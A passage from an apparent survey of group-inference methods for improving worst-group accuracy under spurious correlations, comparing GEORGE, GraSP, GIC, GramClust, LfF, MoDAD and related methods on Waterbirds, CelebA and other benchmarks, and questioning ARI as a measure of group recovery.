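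Group inference is harder when the minority groups are tiny. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) ran group DRO and deep feature reweighting with both true and inferred labels. For most datasets, they used 800 training images, with only 8 in the smallest group. They inferred the groups by clustering heatmaps that show which parts of an image influenced the model, and found that this method struggled with complex features and severe imbalance. In a group of 8 images, a few errors can remove most of the group, whether or not the errors are random.

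Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, argues that precision matters less than recall. He blurs each training image and flags it if a fully trained model's prediction changes. He then divides each class into flagged and unflagged images and retrains with equal weight on all four inferred groups. On Waterbirds, the method flagged 70.4% of the images in the two minority groups (recall), and 36.6% of the flagged images belonged to those groups (precision). Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when he balanced the true groups.

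Looking at the two minority groups separately gives a different picture:

| | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 69.6% | 70.7% |
| Precision within the class (calculated) | 51% | 34% |
| Accuracy with ERM | 57.3% | 77.8% |
| Accuracy with inferred groups | 80.8% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy with true groups | 85.8% | 89.7% |
| Share of the possible gain | 82% | 27% |

Recall is almost the same for both groups, but the one with higher precision gets a much larger part of the gain that true labels would bring. We would expect this if precision determines the weight, since Kumar's method gives the inferred groups fixed, equal shares. By the same calculation as above, waterbirds on land end up with about 13% of the total weight and landbirds on water with about 9%, instead of 25% each. The comparison is only suggestive, because it rests on one dataset and one training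 run, and landbirds on water had less room to improve. But it doesn't support the claim that recall matters more.

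## GraSP: a comparison in which the agreement score misorders the methods

Kumar scored each minority group separately, but clustering papers more often score the whole partition at once with ARI. Zeng and colleagues reported both ARI and worst-group accuracy for four methods: EIIL, GEORGE, FeaSP and their own GraSP (gradient space partitioning). All four train the final model with group DRO, so differences in accuracy should come mostly from the inferred groups. On Waterbirds, GraSP has by far the highest ARI but only the third-best worst-group accuracy.

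### Clustering features or gradients

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) introduced GEORGE in *No Subclass Left Behind*. They train a network with ERM, record its features (the activations in the layer before the output), reduce them to a few dimensions and cluster each class separately. They expected groups to show up in the features because the network's prediction depends only on those features. If the network is much less accurate on waterbirds on land than on waterbirds on water, the features of the two groups must differ. Standard clustering often missed small clusters even when they were well separated, so GEORGE deliberately makes too many clusters and then filters out the spurious ones.

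GraSP clusters gradients instead. The gradient of an example's loss gives the rate at which that loss changes with each of the model's parameters. Zeng and colleagues explain the idea with logistic regression, where the model gives example $i$ the probability $p_i=\sigma(w^\top x_i+b)$ of belonging to class 1. Here $x_i$ is the example's feature vector, $w$ and $b$ are the parameters, and $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. If $y_i$ is the true class, 0 or 1, the gradient is

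$$\nabla_{(w,b)}\,\ell_i=(p_i-y_i)\begin{bmatrix}x_i\\1\end{bmatrix}.$$

This gradient is the feature vector with an extra 1 at the end, multiplied by the model's error. Suppose class 1 is "waterbird". If the model gives a waterbird on water a probability of 98%, the error is −0.02 and the gradient is close to zero. If it gives a waterbird on land a probability of 10%, the error is −0.9 and the gradient is almost as long as the feature vector. The gradients of correctly classified examples therefore cluster near zero, however much their features differ, while those of misclassified examples stay spread out.

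This explains why gradients help when a clustering algorithm uses straight-line distance, but GraSP uses cosine distance, which compares only directions. Within a class, all the errors have the same sign, so multiplying by the error doesn't change the angle between two examples. The benefit must come from the centring step, in which GraSP subtracts the class's average gradient before it measures angles. The average feature vector lies close to the majority group. The average gradient lies between the groups, because badly classified examples have longer gradients and pull the average towards them. After centring, the groups therefore point in different directions.

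GraSP then applies DBSCAN, an algorithm that builds clusters from dense regions and marks isolated points as outliers. GraSP discards the outliers and trains with group DRO on the rest. To isolate the effect of the gradients, Zeng and colleagues included FeaSP (feature space partitioning), which is the same procedure with features in place of gradients.

On Waterbirds, they took features from a network pretrained on ImageNet and used logistic regression both to compute the gradients and as the final model. Clustering the gradients instead of the features raised the ARI from 0.04 to 0.75 with DBSCAN, and from 0.39 to 0.72 with k-means, a simpler clustering algorithm. FeaSP's low ARI is partly due to DBSCAN, since k-means found much better groups in the same features.

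### Four methods on Waterbirds

These are the results on the clean version of Waterbirds, without true group labels for validation except in the last row:

| Method | ARI | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | n/a | 60.8% |
| EIIL | 0.011 | 69.2% |
| FeaSP | 0.042 | 14.2% |
| GEORGE | 0.283 | 75.2% |
| GraSP | 0.745 | 68.5% |
| group DRO (true groups) | 1 | 86.7% |

GraSP closes 30% of the gap between ERM and training with true groups, while GEORGE closes 56%. EIIL's partition is hardly better than chance by ARI, yet its accuracy is slightly higher than GraSP's.

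Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. With $d_i$ for the difference between a method's two ranks and $m$ for the number of methods, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}.$$

From lowest to highest, the order by ARI is EIIL, FeaSP, GEORGE, GraSP, and the order by accuracy is FeaSP, GraSP, EIIL, GEORGE. The squared rank differences add up to 10, so Spearman's $\rho=1-60/60=0$.

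Four points are weak evidence, however, because they have only 24 possible orders, and even perfect agreement would arise by chance one time in 24. The result also depends on a few photographs. Of the 642 waterbirds on land in the test set, EIIL's accuracy corresponds to 444 correct and GraSP's to 440. If GraSP had classified five more correctly, the correlation would be 0.6. Without FeaSP, the correlation is −0.5.

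One reason to leave FeaSP out is that its accuracy is 47 points below ERM's, which suggests that training went badly wrong. Perhaps DBSCAN marked many waterbirds on land as outliers and FeaSP then discarded them. Its worst-group and average accuracies are also identical, to four digits, on the clean data and on a version with added outliers.

The comparison between GEORGE and GraSP is more solid. GEORGE classified 43 more of the 642 photographs correctly than GraSP, although GraSP's ARI was more than twice as high. When Zeng and colleagues used true validation group labels to choose the settings, GEORGE had an ARI of 0.32 and an accuracy of 80.5%, while GraSP had 0.81 and 72.7%. A higher ARI therefore doesn't guarantee higher worst-group accuracy, though one dataset isn't enough to tell how often the two measures rank methods differently.

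Two entries in the same accuracy table look like copying errors and are best ignored. In the version of Waterbirds with added outliers, the worst-group and average accuracies of GEORGE (59.0% and 91.0%) and GraSP (68.0% and 90.0%) are identical to their CivilComments results. GEORGE's unrounded figure, 58.97%, is also impossible for a single run on Waterbirds, because no whole number of correctly classified photographs in any of the four test groups gives that percentage. The table for runs with validation group labels has the same problem. Zeng and colleagues did not revise the preprint after October 2022. They presented a workshop version in 2023, and in its abstract on the conference site they claim better worst-group performance but no longer mention better group identification.

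### COMPAS, synthetic data and CivilComments

Zeng and colleagues tested the same methods on three more datasets. The synthetic one has 1,000 points with two features. In each class, four round clouds of points form the majority group and one forms the minority group. COMPAS contains 7,214 records for predicting whether people will reoffend. Its twelve groups combine the class with sex and three categories of race. For CivilComments, they used four groups.

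| Method | Synthetic, ARI | Synthetic, worst group | COMPAS, ARI | COMPAS, worst group | CivilComments, ARI | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | n/a | 66.7% | n/a | 47.1% | n/a | 46.6% |
| EIIL | −0.01 | 66.7% | 0.00 | 5.9% | 0.00 | 60.6% |
| GEORGE | 0.60 | 53.3% | 0.20 | 44.2% | 0.14 | 59.0% |
| FeaSP | 0.51 | 66.7% | 0.30 | 44.2% | 0.21 | 60.6% |
| GraSP | 0.69 | 80.0% | 0.55 | 47.4% | 0.26 | 68.0% |
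| group DRO (true groups) | 1 | 73.3% | 1 | 46.3% | 1 | 69.4% |

GraSP has the highest ARI and the highest accuracy of the four inference methods on all three datasets. The rank correlations between ARI and accuracy are 0.3 on the synthetic data, 0.9 on COMPAS and 0.6 on CivilComments, so ARI misorders the methods much less on these datasets than on Waterbirds.

But ARI is a poor predictor of the size of the gain. On COMPAS, GraSP recovers the groups far better than the other methods but beats ERM by less than half a point. On CivilComments, its ARI is half as high, but it beats ERM by 21 points and closes 94% of the gap to training with true groups. In earlier experiments, class balancing alone brought most of the possible gain on CivilComments, so GraSP may not have needed accurate groups there.

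Group DRO with the true group labels doesn't help on COMPAS either, scoring almost a point below ERM. Sohoni and colleagues distinguish two reasons for low accuracy on a group. The group may be rare, in which case ERM gives it little weight and group labels can help. Or it may be inherently hard, meaning that no model of the same type could classify it well from the available features. Inherent hardness is plausible here, since ERM gets only 68% of all COMPAS test cases right. The worst group may also be tiny. The worst-group accuracies of ERM and EIIL, 47.06% and 5.88%, equal 8/17 and 1/17, and in a group of 17 people one prediction changes accuracy by almost six points.

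On the synthetic data, worst-group accuracy is 6.7 points higher with GraSP than with true groups. Zeng and colleagues suggest that clustering by gradients helps training focus on harder examples. If so, GraSP's errors would be the opposite of the harmful ones in the BARACK section, where the group classifier missed the hardest members of a rare group. The minority examples that GraSP puts in the majority cluster should mostly be ones the model already classifies correctly, which need no extra weight. The evidence for this is weak, because all the worst-group accuracies on the synthetic data are multiples of 1/15, so GraSP's advantage is probably one test point. With 5% of the labels flipped, the two methods tie at 80.0%.

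### Why ARI can mislead

ARI depends mainly on the large groups, as the pair counts for Waterbirds showed earlier. Warrens and van der Hoef (2019), in *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs*, proved this by rewriting ARI as a weighted average of scores for single groups:

$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{\sum_k P_k\,u_k+\sum_{k'}Q_{k'}\,v_{k'}}{\sum_k P_k+\sum_{k'}Q_{k'}}.$$

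Here $u_k$ is the share of pairs in true group $k$ that the inferred partition keeps together, and $v_{k'}$ is the share of pairs in inferred group $k'$ that come from the same true group, both corrected for chance. The weights $P_k$ and $Q_{k'}$ are the numbers of pairs in true group $k$ and inferred group $k'$.

The effect is strong even when sizes differ only moderately. Warrens and van der Hoef give an example with two groups of 20 objects and two of 8. A partition that recovers the large groups perfectly and mixes up the small ones completely has an ARI of 0.90, while one that does the reverse has an ARI of 0.36. They warn that this is a drawback when the small groups are the interesting ones, as they always are for worst-group accuracy.

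ARI also penalises splits that do no harm. Suppose an algorithm recovers the four Waterbirds groups perfectly, except that it randomly divides the landbirds on land into four equal parts. Each part has nearly the same average loss as the whole group, so the highest group loss, which group DRO minimises, hardly changes. But ARI falls from 1 to 0.28, the same as GEORGE's score in the Waterbirds comparison. GEORGE makes many clusters by design, so some of its low ARI may come from splits like this.

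Sohoni and colleagues saw such a split in ISIC, a collection of photographs of skin lesions in which about half of the benign cases show a coloured patch. The cluster that best matched the benign images without a patch had a recall of only 59%, because the algorithm had divided these images into several clusters. Merging them raised recall above 97%, with precision above 99%. One of the clusters consisted mostly of lesions that had needed a biopsy, so the split reflected a real medical distinction, even though it lowered both recall and ARI.

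EIIL has a different problem because it divides the whole training set into two environments, whereas the other three methods cluster each class separately. The ideal split for Waterbirds would put the 4,555 photographs whose background matches the bird in one environment and the other 240 in the second. Combined with the class labels, this split gives the four true groups, for an ARI of 1. But if the two environments are compared directly with the four groups, the same split scores only 0.26, which is lower than GEORGE's score.

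EIIL's published score of 0.011 can't come from combining its environments with the class labels over the whole dataset, because even a random even split would then score about 0.39. Either the calculation compared two environments with four groups, which understates the quality of the split, or it scored each class separately, in which case EIIL's environments were almost unrelated to the backgrounds. Zeng and colleagues attribute the low score to EIIL's criterion, which its inventors designed to find environments, not groups.

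Finally, ARI can't reflect anything that happens after the groups are fixed. Sohoni and colleagues got 76.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with GEORGE when they chose the stopping point by accuracy on the worst cluster in a validation set reweighted to match the training proportions. Without the reweighting, minority groups counted more in this choice, and worst-group accuracy rose to 83.3%. Both versions used the same training clusters and no true group labels. This seven-point difference is as large as the one between GEORGE and GraSP.

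### GEORGE's scores for single groups

Precision and recall for the worst group explain GEORGE's results on CelebA better than ARI could. Sohoni and colleagues clustered two kinds of features there and kept group DRO as the second step. The first came from their own ERM model and the second from BiT, a network pretrained on very large image collections. In every trial, precision and recall for blond men were at least as high as in this table:

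| Features for clustering | Precision | Recall | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM model | 14% | 88% | 53.7% |
| BiT | 93% | 68% | 87.3% |

Worst-group accuracy was 40.3% with ERM alone and 89.3% with group DRO using true labels. The cluster found with BiT features misses more blond men than the one found with ERM features, but worst-group accuracy is 34 points higher. Precision can explain this. Blond men receive about 14% of any weight group DRO gives to the ERM cluster, compared with 93% for the BiT cluster. This is further evidence against treating recall as more important than precision, but it comes from a single dataset, and BiT features gave worse results than ERM features on the other three.

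On Waterbirds, GEORGE's precision and recall for waterbirds on land were 19% and 91%, close to the 19% and 88% of JTT's error set. Yet JTT reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, ten points above GEORGE. JTT had true validation group labels, and GEORGE reached 83.8% when it had them too, so most of the difference may come from model selection.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) proposes another method that needs no group labels and outperforms GEORGE on almost every benchmark.

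### GramClust: imperfect groups that beat the true ones

Roburin, Corbière and colleagues (2022), in *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness*, scored their clusters by matching accuracy, the share of examples that land in the right group when each cluster is paired with a true group in the best possible way. Their method, GramClust, briefly trains a network and computes a Gram matrix for each image, which records how strongly each pair of the network's feature channels is active at the same places. Gram matrices capture texture and colour but not layout, so they suit backgrounds well. GramClust then divides the images into two clusters with k-means, combines the clusters with the class labels and trains with group DRO.

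GramClust's matching accuracy on the Waterbirds validation set was 93.4%. Worst-group accuracy on the test set was 85.3% with its inferred groups, compared with 83.9% for group DRO with true labels and the same hyperparameters. Roburin and colleagues think ambiguous backgrounds may explain why the inferred groups did better. Among the mismatches, they found "land" scenes that are mostly water and "water" scenes full of vegetation. If GramClust labels such images by what they show, some of its errors could help training even though they lower matching accuracy.

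The advantage over true labels is only 1.4 points, and 83.9% is a low result for group DRO on Waterbirds, where Liu and colleagues reported 91.4%. The advantage also didn't recur on the other two datasets. On CelebA, GramClust reached 80.3%, compared with 85.7% for true labels. The third dataset consists of objects pasted onto several kinds of background. When Roburin and colleagues broke the link between object and background in the test images, GramClust scored 73.2%, compared with 79.0% for true labels.

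GramClust also gives some direct evidence that extra splits do little harm. When Roburin and colleagues increased the number of clusters from 2 to as many as 32, worst-group accuracy on the validation set fell slightly but stayed above that of ERM and about level with that of group DRO. If 32 clusters divided each true Waterbirds group into 16 equal parts without error, the ARI would be only 0.05.

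*SAGE* (2026) reports a gain in worst-group accuracy with clusters that, for other reasons, match the groups poorly. It clusters images by their features from CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, and uses the rare clusters to guide the generation of extra training images. On MetaShift, where the task is to tell cats from dogs and the spurious attribute is an object such as a sofa or a bike, the clusters match the spurious attribute less closely than they do on the bird and face datasets. Worst-group accuracy still improves, but the generated images may help for reasons unrelated to the groups.

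## GIC: does better recovery raise accuracy when the training step is held fixed?

GramClust and SAGE raised worst-group accuracy with imperfect groups, but better groups might have raised it further. Testing this requires changing the inferred groups while keeping the training step fixed. Han and Zou do this for four different training steps in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, and their results are the best evidence that accurate inference helps. Their own inference method is GIC, short for "group inference via data comparison".

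### A classifier for the spurious attribute

GIC trains a classifier to predict the spurious attribute without any labels for it. The method assumes that the attribute is correlated with the class label in the training data, and that the strength of this correlation changes in a dataset with different group proportions. GIC therefore needs a second dataset, called the comparison data, for which Han and Zou mostly use the validation set.

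If $y$ is the class label and $\hat a$ is the guessed attribute, the classifier minimises

$$H(y,\hat a)\;-\;\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{train}}(y\mid\hat a)\,\big\|\,P_{\text{comp}}(y\mid\hat a)\big).$$

The cross-entropy $H$ is low when the guess predicts the class well in the training data. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The constant $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two terms.

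Suppose the classifier guesses the background perfectly on Waterbirds. In the training set, 85% of the images with a water background show waterbirds, but in the validation set only about 22% do. For land backgrounds, the figures are 2% and 22%. These differences make the divergence large. If the classifier recognised the bird instead, its guess would predict the class perfectly in both datasets and the divergence would be zero. The second term therefore favours the background over the bird. GIC then combines the guessed background with the class label to form four groups.

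With $\gamma=0$, GIC trains a model only to predict the class label, so it becomes an ERM-based method that identifies minority examples by the model's mistakes. GIC can also work without class labels in the comparison data. It then uses the divergence between the distributions of image features, which Han and Zou show is a lower bound on the original divergence under their assumptions.

They measured the precision and recall of the inferred minority groups and compared GIC with two baselines, ERM-based inference and EI, the inference step of EIIL. GIC's recall is above 60% on all four of their datasets, and above 80% on CelebA, CivilComments and a set of coloured digits. Its precision is higher than the baselines' on almost all datasets. They show these scores in a bar chart without exact values, so it is hard to work out how much accuracy each point of recall or precision adds.

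### Three inference methods and four training steps

Han and Zou combined each inference method with group DRO, subsampling, upweighting and Mixup. Mixup trains on blends of two examples, which here either share a class and differ in the spurious attribute, or share the attribute and differ in class. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The figures for true groups come from group DRO and from LISA, an earlier method that uses Mixup with true group labels.

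| Dataset | Training step | ERM-based groups | EI groups | GIC groups | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | group DRO | 75.6% | 77.2%* | 80.2% | 89.9% |
| | subsampling | 79.4% | 81.9% | 83.5% | n/a |
| | upweighting | 83.8%* | 81.3% | 84.1% | n/a |
| | Mixup | 82.1% | 85.7% | 86.3% | 89.2% |
| CelebA | group DRO | 77.2% | 81.7%* | 82.1% | 87.2% |
| | subsampling | 78.5% | 82.8% | 86.1% | n/a |
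| | upweighting | 81.5%* | 84.8% | 87.2% | n/a |
| | Mixup | 80.6% | 84.9% | 89.4% | 89.3% |

GIC's groups give higher worst-group accuracy than both ERM-based groups and EI groups in all eight rows. The largest gain over ERM-based groups is on CelebA under Mixup, where worst-group accuracy rises from 80.6% to 89.4%. The smallest is on Waterbirds under upweighting, from 83.8% to 84.1%. These GIC results use comparison data with class labels. Without those labels, GIC still beats ERM-based groups in seven rows and EI groups in six.

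The training step matters about as much as the groups. GIC's groups are better than ERM-based ones by 3.3 points on Waterbirds and 6.8 on CelebA, averaged over the four training steps. Mixup is better than group DRO by 7.0 points on Waterbirds and 4.6 on CelebA, averaged over the three inference methods. On Waterbirds, ERM-based groups with Mixup do better than GIC's groups with group DRO.

The four entries with an asterisk may not come from matched runs. Upweighting with ERM-based groups is the same method as JTT, and group DRO with EI groups is EIIL. The entries equal the JTT and EIIL results in the paper's main comparison, including the standard deviations. The two on CelebA also equal the figures in Yang and colleagues' table, so they probably come from an older common source. Without the asterisked entries, GIC's gain over ERM-based groups is 4.1 to 4.6 points on Waterbirds and 4.9 to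 8.8 on CelebA. The gain of 0.3 points may therefore reflect different experimental settings more than differences between the groups.

GIC's advantage on CelebA is surprising, because the comparison data are almost useless. In the training set, 2.0% of the men and 24.2% of the women are blond, and in the validation set the figures are 2.2% and 25.2%, so the divergence is close to zero even if the classifier guesses gender perfectly. Much of the gain probably comes from something else, perhaps because GIC trains only a single layer on features from a network that never learned to recognise hair colour.

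In a more controlled experiment, Han and Zou kept the CelebA training set, the test set and all settings fixed, and used true group labels to give the comparison data four different group proportions. Worst-group accuracy rose as the proportions moved further from those of the training data. With nearly identical proportions, it was still higher than with ERM but varied more from run to run. They then ran GIC again after adjusting the proportions with its own inferred groups instead of true labels. With subsampling as the training step, this raised worst-group accuracy from 86.1% to 89.1%, although the first figure has a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

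These results support the claim that better groups help, but not the stronger claim in the paper's title that robustness *requires* them. The results also depend on true group labels in the validation set, which Han and Zou used to choose when to stop training. Without a stopping point chosen this way, GIC's worst-group accuracy falls by two to six points, about as much as better groups raise it.

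### Mistakes that follow hair length

According to Han and Zou, GIC groups images that look alike even if their human labels differ, which they call *semantic consistency*. On CelebA, 92% of the images that GIC puts in the wrong group are of women placed with the men, and many of these women have short hair or wear something that hides their hair. The other 8% are of men placed with the women, mostly men with long hair. On Waterbirds, 71% of the mistakes are water backgrounds that GIC groups with land, often because they contain trees or other greenery. Roburin and colleagues had noticed similar backgrounds among GramClust's mismatches.

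Such mistakes are bad for methods that resample the inferred groups. Blond women outnumber blond men by more than sixteen to one, so if GIC placed 5% of the women with the men, over 1,100 women would join a group with at most 1,387 men. Nearly half of any extra weight on that group would then go to women.

Han and Zou argue that the same mistakes can be useful for Mixup. Mixing a blond woman with a blond man is meant to produce a blond face that no longer looks typically female. If the man has long hair, the mixed image may still look female. A short-haired woman whom GIC wrongly placed in the male group might work better. This could explain how GIC performs as well as true group labels under Mixup despite its errors.

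The accuracies give this explanation little support. On CelebA, GIC with Mixup scores 89.4% and LISA 89.3%, a smaller difference than misclassifying one more of the 180 blond men in the test set would make. GIC trails LISA by 0.1 points on CivilComments and by 2.9 points on Waterbirds, although it makes the same kind of mistake on Waterbirds. Han and Zou present their explanation as a possibility and illustrate it with example images, but they don't test it. Repeating BARACK's random-error control with GIC's groups and Mixup would be a suitable test.

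Their cross-table allows a rough, indirect check of whether GIC's mistakes are especially suited to Mixup. If they are, switching from group DRO to Mixup should narrow the accuracy gap between GIC and true labels more than it narrows the gap for the other methods. The next table shows each method's gap from true labels with the same training step.

| Inferred groups | Waterbirds, group DRO | Waterbirds, Mixup | CelebA, group DRO | CelebA, Mixup |
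|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM-based | 14.3 | 7.1 | 10.0 | 8.7 |
| EI | 12.7 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| GIC | 9.7 | 2.9 | 5.1 | −0.1 |

On Waterbirds, the shortfall shrinks by seven to nine points for every method, and least for GIC. Mixup seems to tolerate wrong group labels of any kind there. On CelebA, the shortfall shrinks by about one point for the two baselines and by five for GIC, as the explanation predicts. Agreement on one dataset out of two is weak support for the explanation, especially since the EI results for group DRO are among the entries that may not be matched.

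### Spurious attributes that networks learn slowly

JTT and SPARE rely on a network learning the spurious attribute very early. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) made inference harder by building two versions of SpuCoSun, a dataset in which the task is to recognise four kinds of scene and the spurious attribute is an object in the picture.

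In the fast version, each kind of object has only one form, so the sports equipment, for example, is always a golf ball. In the slow version it can be a golf ball, a basketball or a tennis ball, and the network takes longer to learn the attribute. The images are otherwise the same. In both versions, 98.5% of the images in each class show the usual object, and the network still learns the object before the scene.

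| Method | Groups used in training | Worst-group accuracy, fast | Worst-group accuracy, slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| JTT | inferred | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | inferred | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | inferred | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| group DRO | true | 64.7% | 65.5% |
| group-balanced batches | true | 64.4% | 69.9% |

ERM and both methods with true groups do better on the slow version, so the classification task has not become harder. But JTT loses eight points and SPARE loses four. Joshi and colleagues also found that the inference methods mistake more minority examples for majority ones in the slow version. They attribute this to the first model using some of the real features early in training, which makes it handle minority examples better than these methods assume. The researchers changed only the spurious object, so this is good evidence that worse recovery lowered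 the final accuracy.

On SpuCoSun, EIIL is as accurate as group DRO on true groups. The two are directly comparable because EIIL trains with group DRO. Joshi and colleagues also ran both on four other datasets, including UrbanCars, which has several spurious attributes, and their own SpuCoAnimals, which has two classes of birds and two of dogs on matching backgrounds.

| Dataset | ERM | EIIL (inferred groups) | Group DRO (true groups) |
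|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 80.1% | 83.5% | 85.7% |
| CelebA | 78.7% | 78.9% | 89.4% |
| UrbanCars | 56.8% | 78.9% | 78.9% |
| SpuCoAnimals | 39.0% | 64.9% | 67.1% |
| SpuCoSun (slow) | 29.3% | 65.9% | 65.5% |

True groups do much better than EIIL's groups only on CelebA, where EIIL is no better than ERM. On the other datasets, EIIL's groups do as well as true groups or come within about two points. Changing the training step helps more than switching to true groups on SpuCoSun, where group-balanced batches beat group DRO by over four points with the same true groups.

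Joshi and colleagues also made a more direct comparison in the benchmark. On three datasets, they varied the settings of each inference method, measured how accurately it separated majority from minority examples, and compared that with the final worst-group accuracy. The two were strongly and positively correlated, though slightly less so for SPARE. They suggest choosing settings by the quality of the groups, which would take about a hundredth of the computation needed to train a final model for every setting. But the range of settings was wide, and poor ones can reduce a method's accuracy by more than half, so the correlation mainly shows that very bad groups lead to very bad models. It is weaker evidence about whether improving groups that are already good would help.

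### How many minority examples does a method need to find?

Related papers call examples in minority groups *bias-conflicting* and try to separate them from the rest. Most of their experiments report accuracy averaged over groups or accuracy on minority examples, not worst-group accuracy. They are useful here because several change the inference step and keep the second training step fixed.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias*, compared seven ways of finding minority examples. Their second step, gradient alignment, keeps adjusting the weight of the presumed majority examples. In each batch it multiplies their loss by

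$$r=\frac{\sum_{i\in \text{minority}}(1-p_i)}{\gamma\sum_{i\in \text{majority}}(1-p_i)},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class of example $i$, and $\gamma$ is a constant between 1 and 1.6 in their main experiments. The quantity $1-p_i$ is proportional to the example's influence on the next update, so the formula keeps the influence of the two sets in a fixed ratio.

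The comparison uses two datasets. In a ten-colour version of MNIST's handwritten digits, 98% of the images of each digit have that digit's usual colour. In a version of CelebA with balanced classes, 1% of the images belong to minority groups. Thresholds were chosen to give all the methods similar precision, 91% to 100% on the digits and 78% to 80% on CelebA, so the methods differ mainly in recall. Accuracy in this table is the average over groups.

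| How the first model finds minority examples | Digits, recall | Digits, accuracy | CelebA, recall | CelebA, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary full training | 0.8% | 49.2% | 1.5% | 78.9% |
| early stopping, as in JTT | 2.2% | 58.9% | 20.6% | 86.2% |
| scores averaged over epochs | 5.5% | 62.7% | 16.2% | 82.8% |
| a loss that favours easy examples | 23.4% | 76.6% | 16.9% | 84.2% |
| the same loss, averaged over epochs | 45.7% | 86.3% | 27.3% | 86.2% |
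| training on confident examples, averaged | 67.9% | 88.9% | 39.6% | 87.9% |
| the same with two models | 84.8% | 89.5% | 50.0% | 89.1% |
| no second step (ERM) | n/a | 73.6% | n/a | 77.4% |

Accuracy never falls as recall rises on either dataset, but the gains get smaller. On the digits, raising recall from 5.5% to 45.7% adds 24 points of accuracy, and raising it further to 84.8% adds only three. On CelebA, recovering half of the minority examples gives 89.1% accuracy, compared with 92.3% when gradient alignment uses true labels.

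When recall is very low, the method does worse on the digits than ordinary training. The training set has 60,000 images and 1,200 minority examples, so a recall of 0.8% means about ten images. Once the model has memorised those ten, their $1-p_i$ is nearly zero, and so is $r$. The model then learns almost nothing more from the rest of the data, even if precision is high. In the experiments with Kumar's method and GEORGE, recall was already fairly high, and accuracy seemed to depend on precision. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, precision is high, and accuracy depends instead on how many different minority examples the method finds.

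Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, improved the inference by changing the data of the first model. They worked with "learning from failure" (LfF), which trains a biased model and a final model side by side. LfF weights each example in the final model's loss by

$$w(x)=\frac{\ell_B(x)}{\ell_B(x)+\ell_D(x)},$$

where $\ell_B$ is the biased model's loss on the example and $\ell_D$ is the final model's. An example that only the biased model gets wrong has a weight close to 1. The weights work as a soft guess at the minority groups, and they should be better if the biased model relies on nothing but the spurious attribute.

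Lee and colleagues used true labels to remove part of the data from the biased model's training set, but always trained the final model on all the data. They used the coloured digits, the face dataset BFFHQ, where the task is to predict age and the spurious attribute is gender, and pictures of dogs and cats, where the spurious attribute is colour. Minority examples made up 1% of each training set. The table gives accuracy on test sets without the spurious correlation.

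| Majority examples kept | Minority examples kept | Coloured digits | BFFHQ | Dogs and cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 58.5% | 62.1% | 53.1% |
| 100% | 60% | 73.9% | 74.0% | 71.0% |
| 100% | 20% | 81.6% | 79.4% | 79.2% |
| 60% | 20% | 75.8% | 75.9% | 63.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 63.2% | 69.1% | 60.8% |

Removing four fifths of the minority examples from the biased model's data raises final accuracy by 17 to 26 points. The final model's data and training rule stay the same, so only the inference step changes. Much of the gain disappears if most of the majority examples are removed too, because the biased model no longer learns the spurious attribute well. The gains are so large partly because this version of LfF trains its biased model with an ordinary loss. With LfF's usual loss, accuracy on BFFHQ is already 69.2%, and a practical version of the removal, which finds minority examples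 without true labels, raises it to 75.1%.

The benefit of better inference also depends on the dataset. *Looking at Model Debiasing through the Lens of Anomaly Detection* (Pastore, Ciranni and colleagues, 2024) presents MoDAD, which identifies minority examples as outliers among a biased model's features, using a separate outlier detector for each class. On Waterbirds, MoDAD recovers minority examples with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.70, compared with 0.42 for JTT and 0.36 for GEORGE, according to published figures.

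They then ran MoDAD's second step with other inferred groups. This step fine-tunes a biased model with extra copies and altered versions of the presumed minority images. The next table gives accuracy on minority test examples.

| Inferred groups in MoDAD's second step | Waterbirds | BFFHQ |
|---|---|---|
| none (ERM) | 84.3% | 60.1% |
| one outlier detector for all classes | 86.0% | 59.7% |
| JTT's error set | 87.9% | 61.1% |
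| one outlier detector per class | 89.4% | 68.3% |

On Waterbirds, MoDAD's groups are 1.5 points better than JTT's, less than the standard deviation of 1.7. On BFFHQ they are 7.2 points better, and JTT's groups barely improve on ERM. BFFHQ has fewer minority examples than Waterbirds, about 96 images (0.5%) compared with 240 (5%), so an inference method that misses many of them may leave the second step with too few to learn from.

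Pastore and colleagues also compared inferred groups with true ones on a dataset of small photographs, where each class mostly has its own type of image distortion. With 2% minority examples, MoDAD had an F1 score of 0.80 and closed 72% of the gap in average accuracy between ERM and the same training step with true labels. With 0.5%, the F1 score was 0.68 and MoDAD closed 40% of the gap. Rarer minority examples are harder to learn from, but this also affects training with true labels.

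### Group inference with vision-language models

More recent methods can use the text side of a model such as CLIP. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, use it to build a first model that knows as little as possible about the class. Their method (PPA) works as follows:

1. Turn the class names into text features with prompts such as "a photo of a waterbird". Remove the directions of these text features from every image's features, and train a linear classifier on what is left, with a correction for unequal classes.
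2. Treat the examples that this classifier gets wrong as the minority groups. Train a second linear classifier on the full features to predict the inferred groups, with a correction for their unequal sizes.
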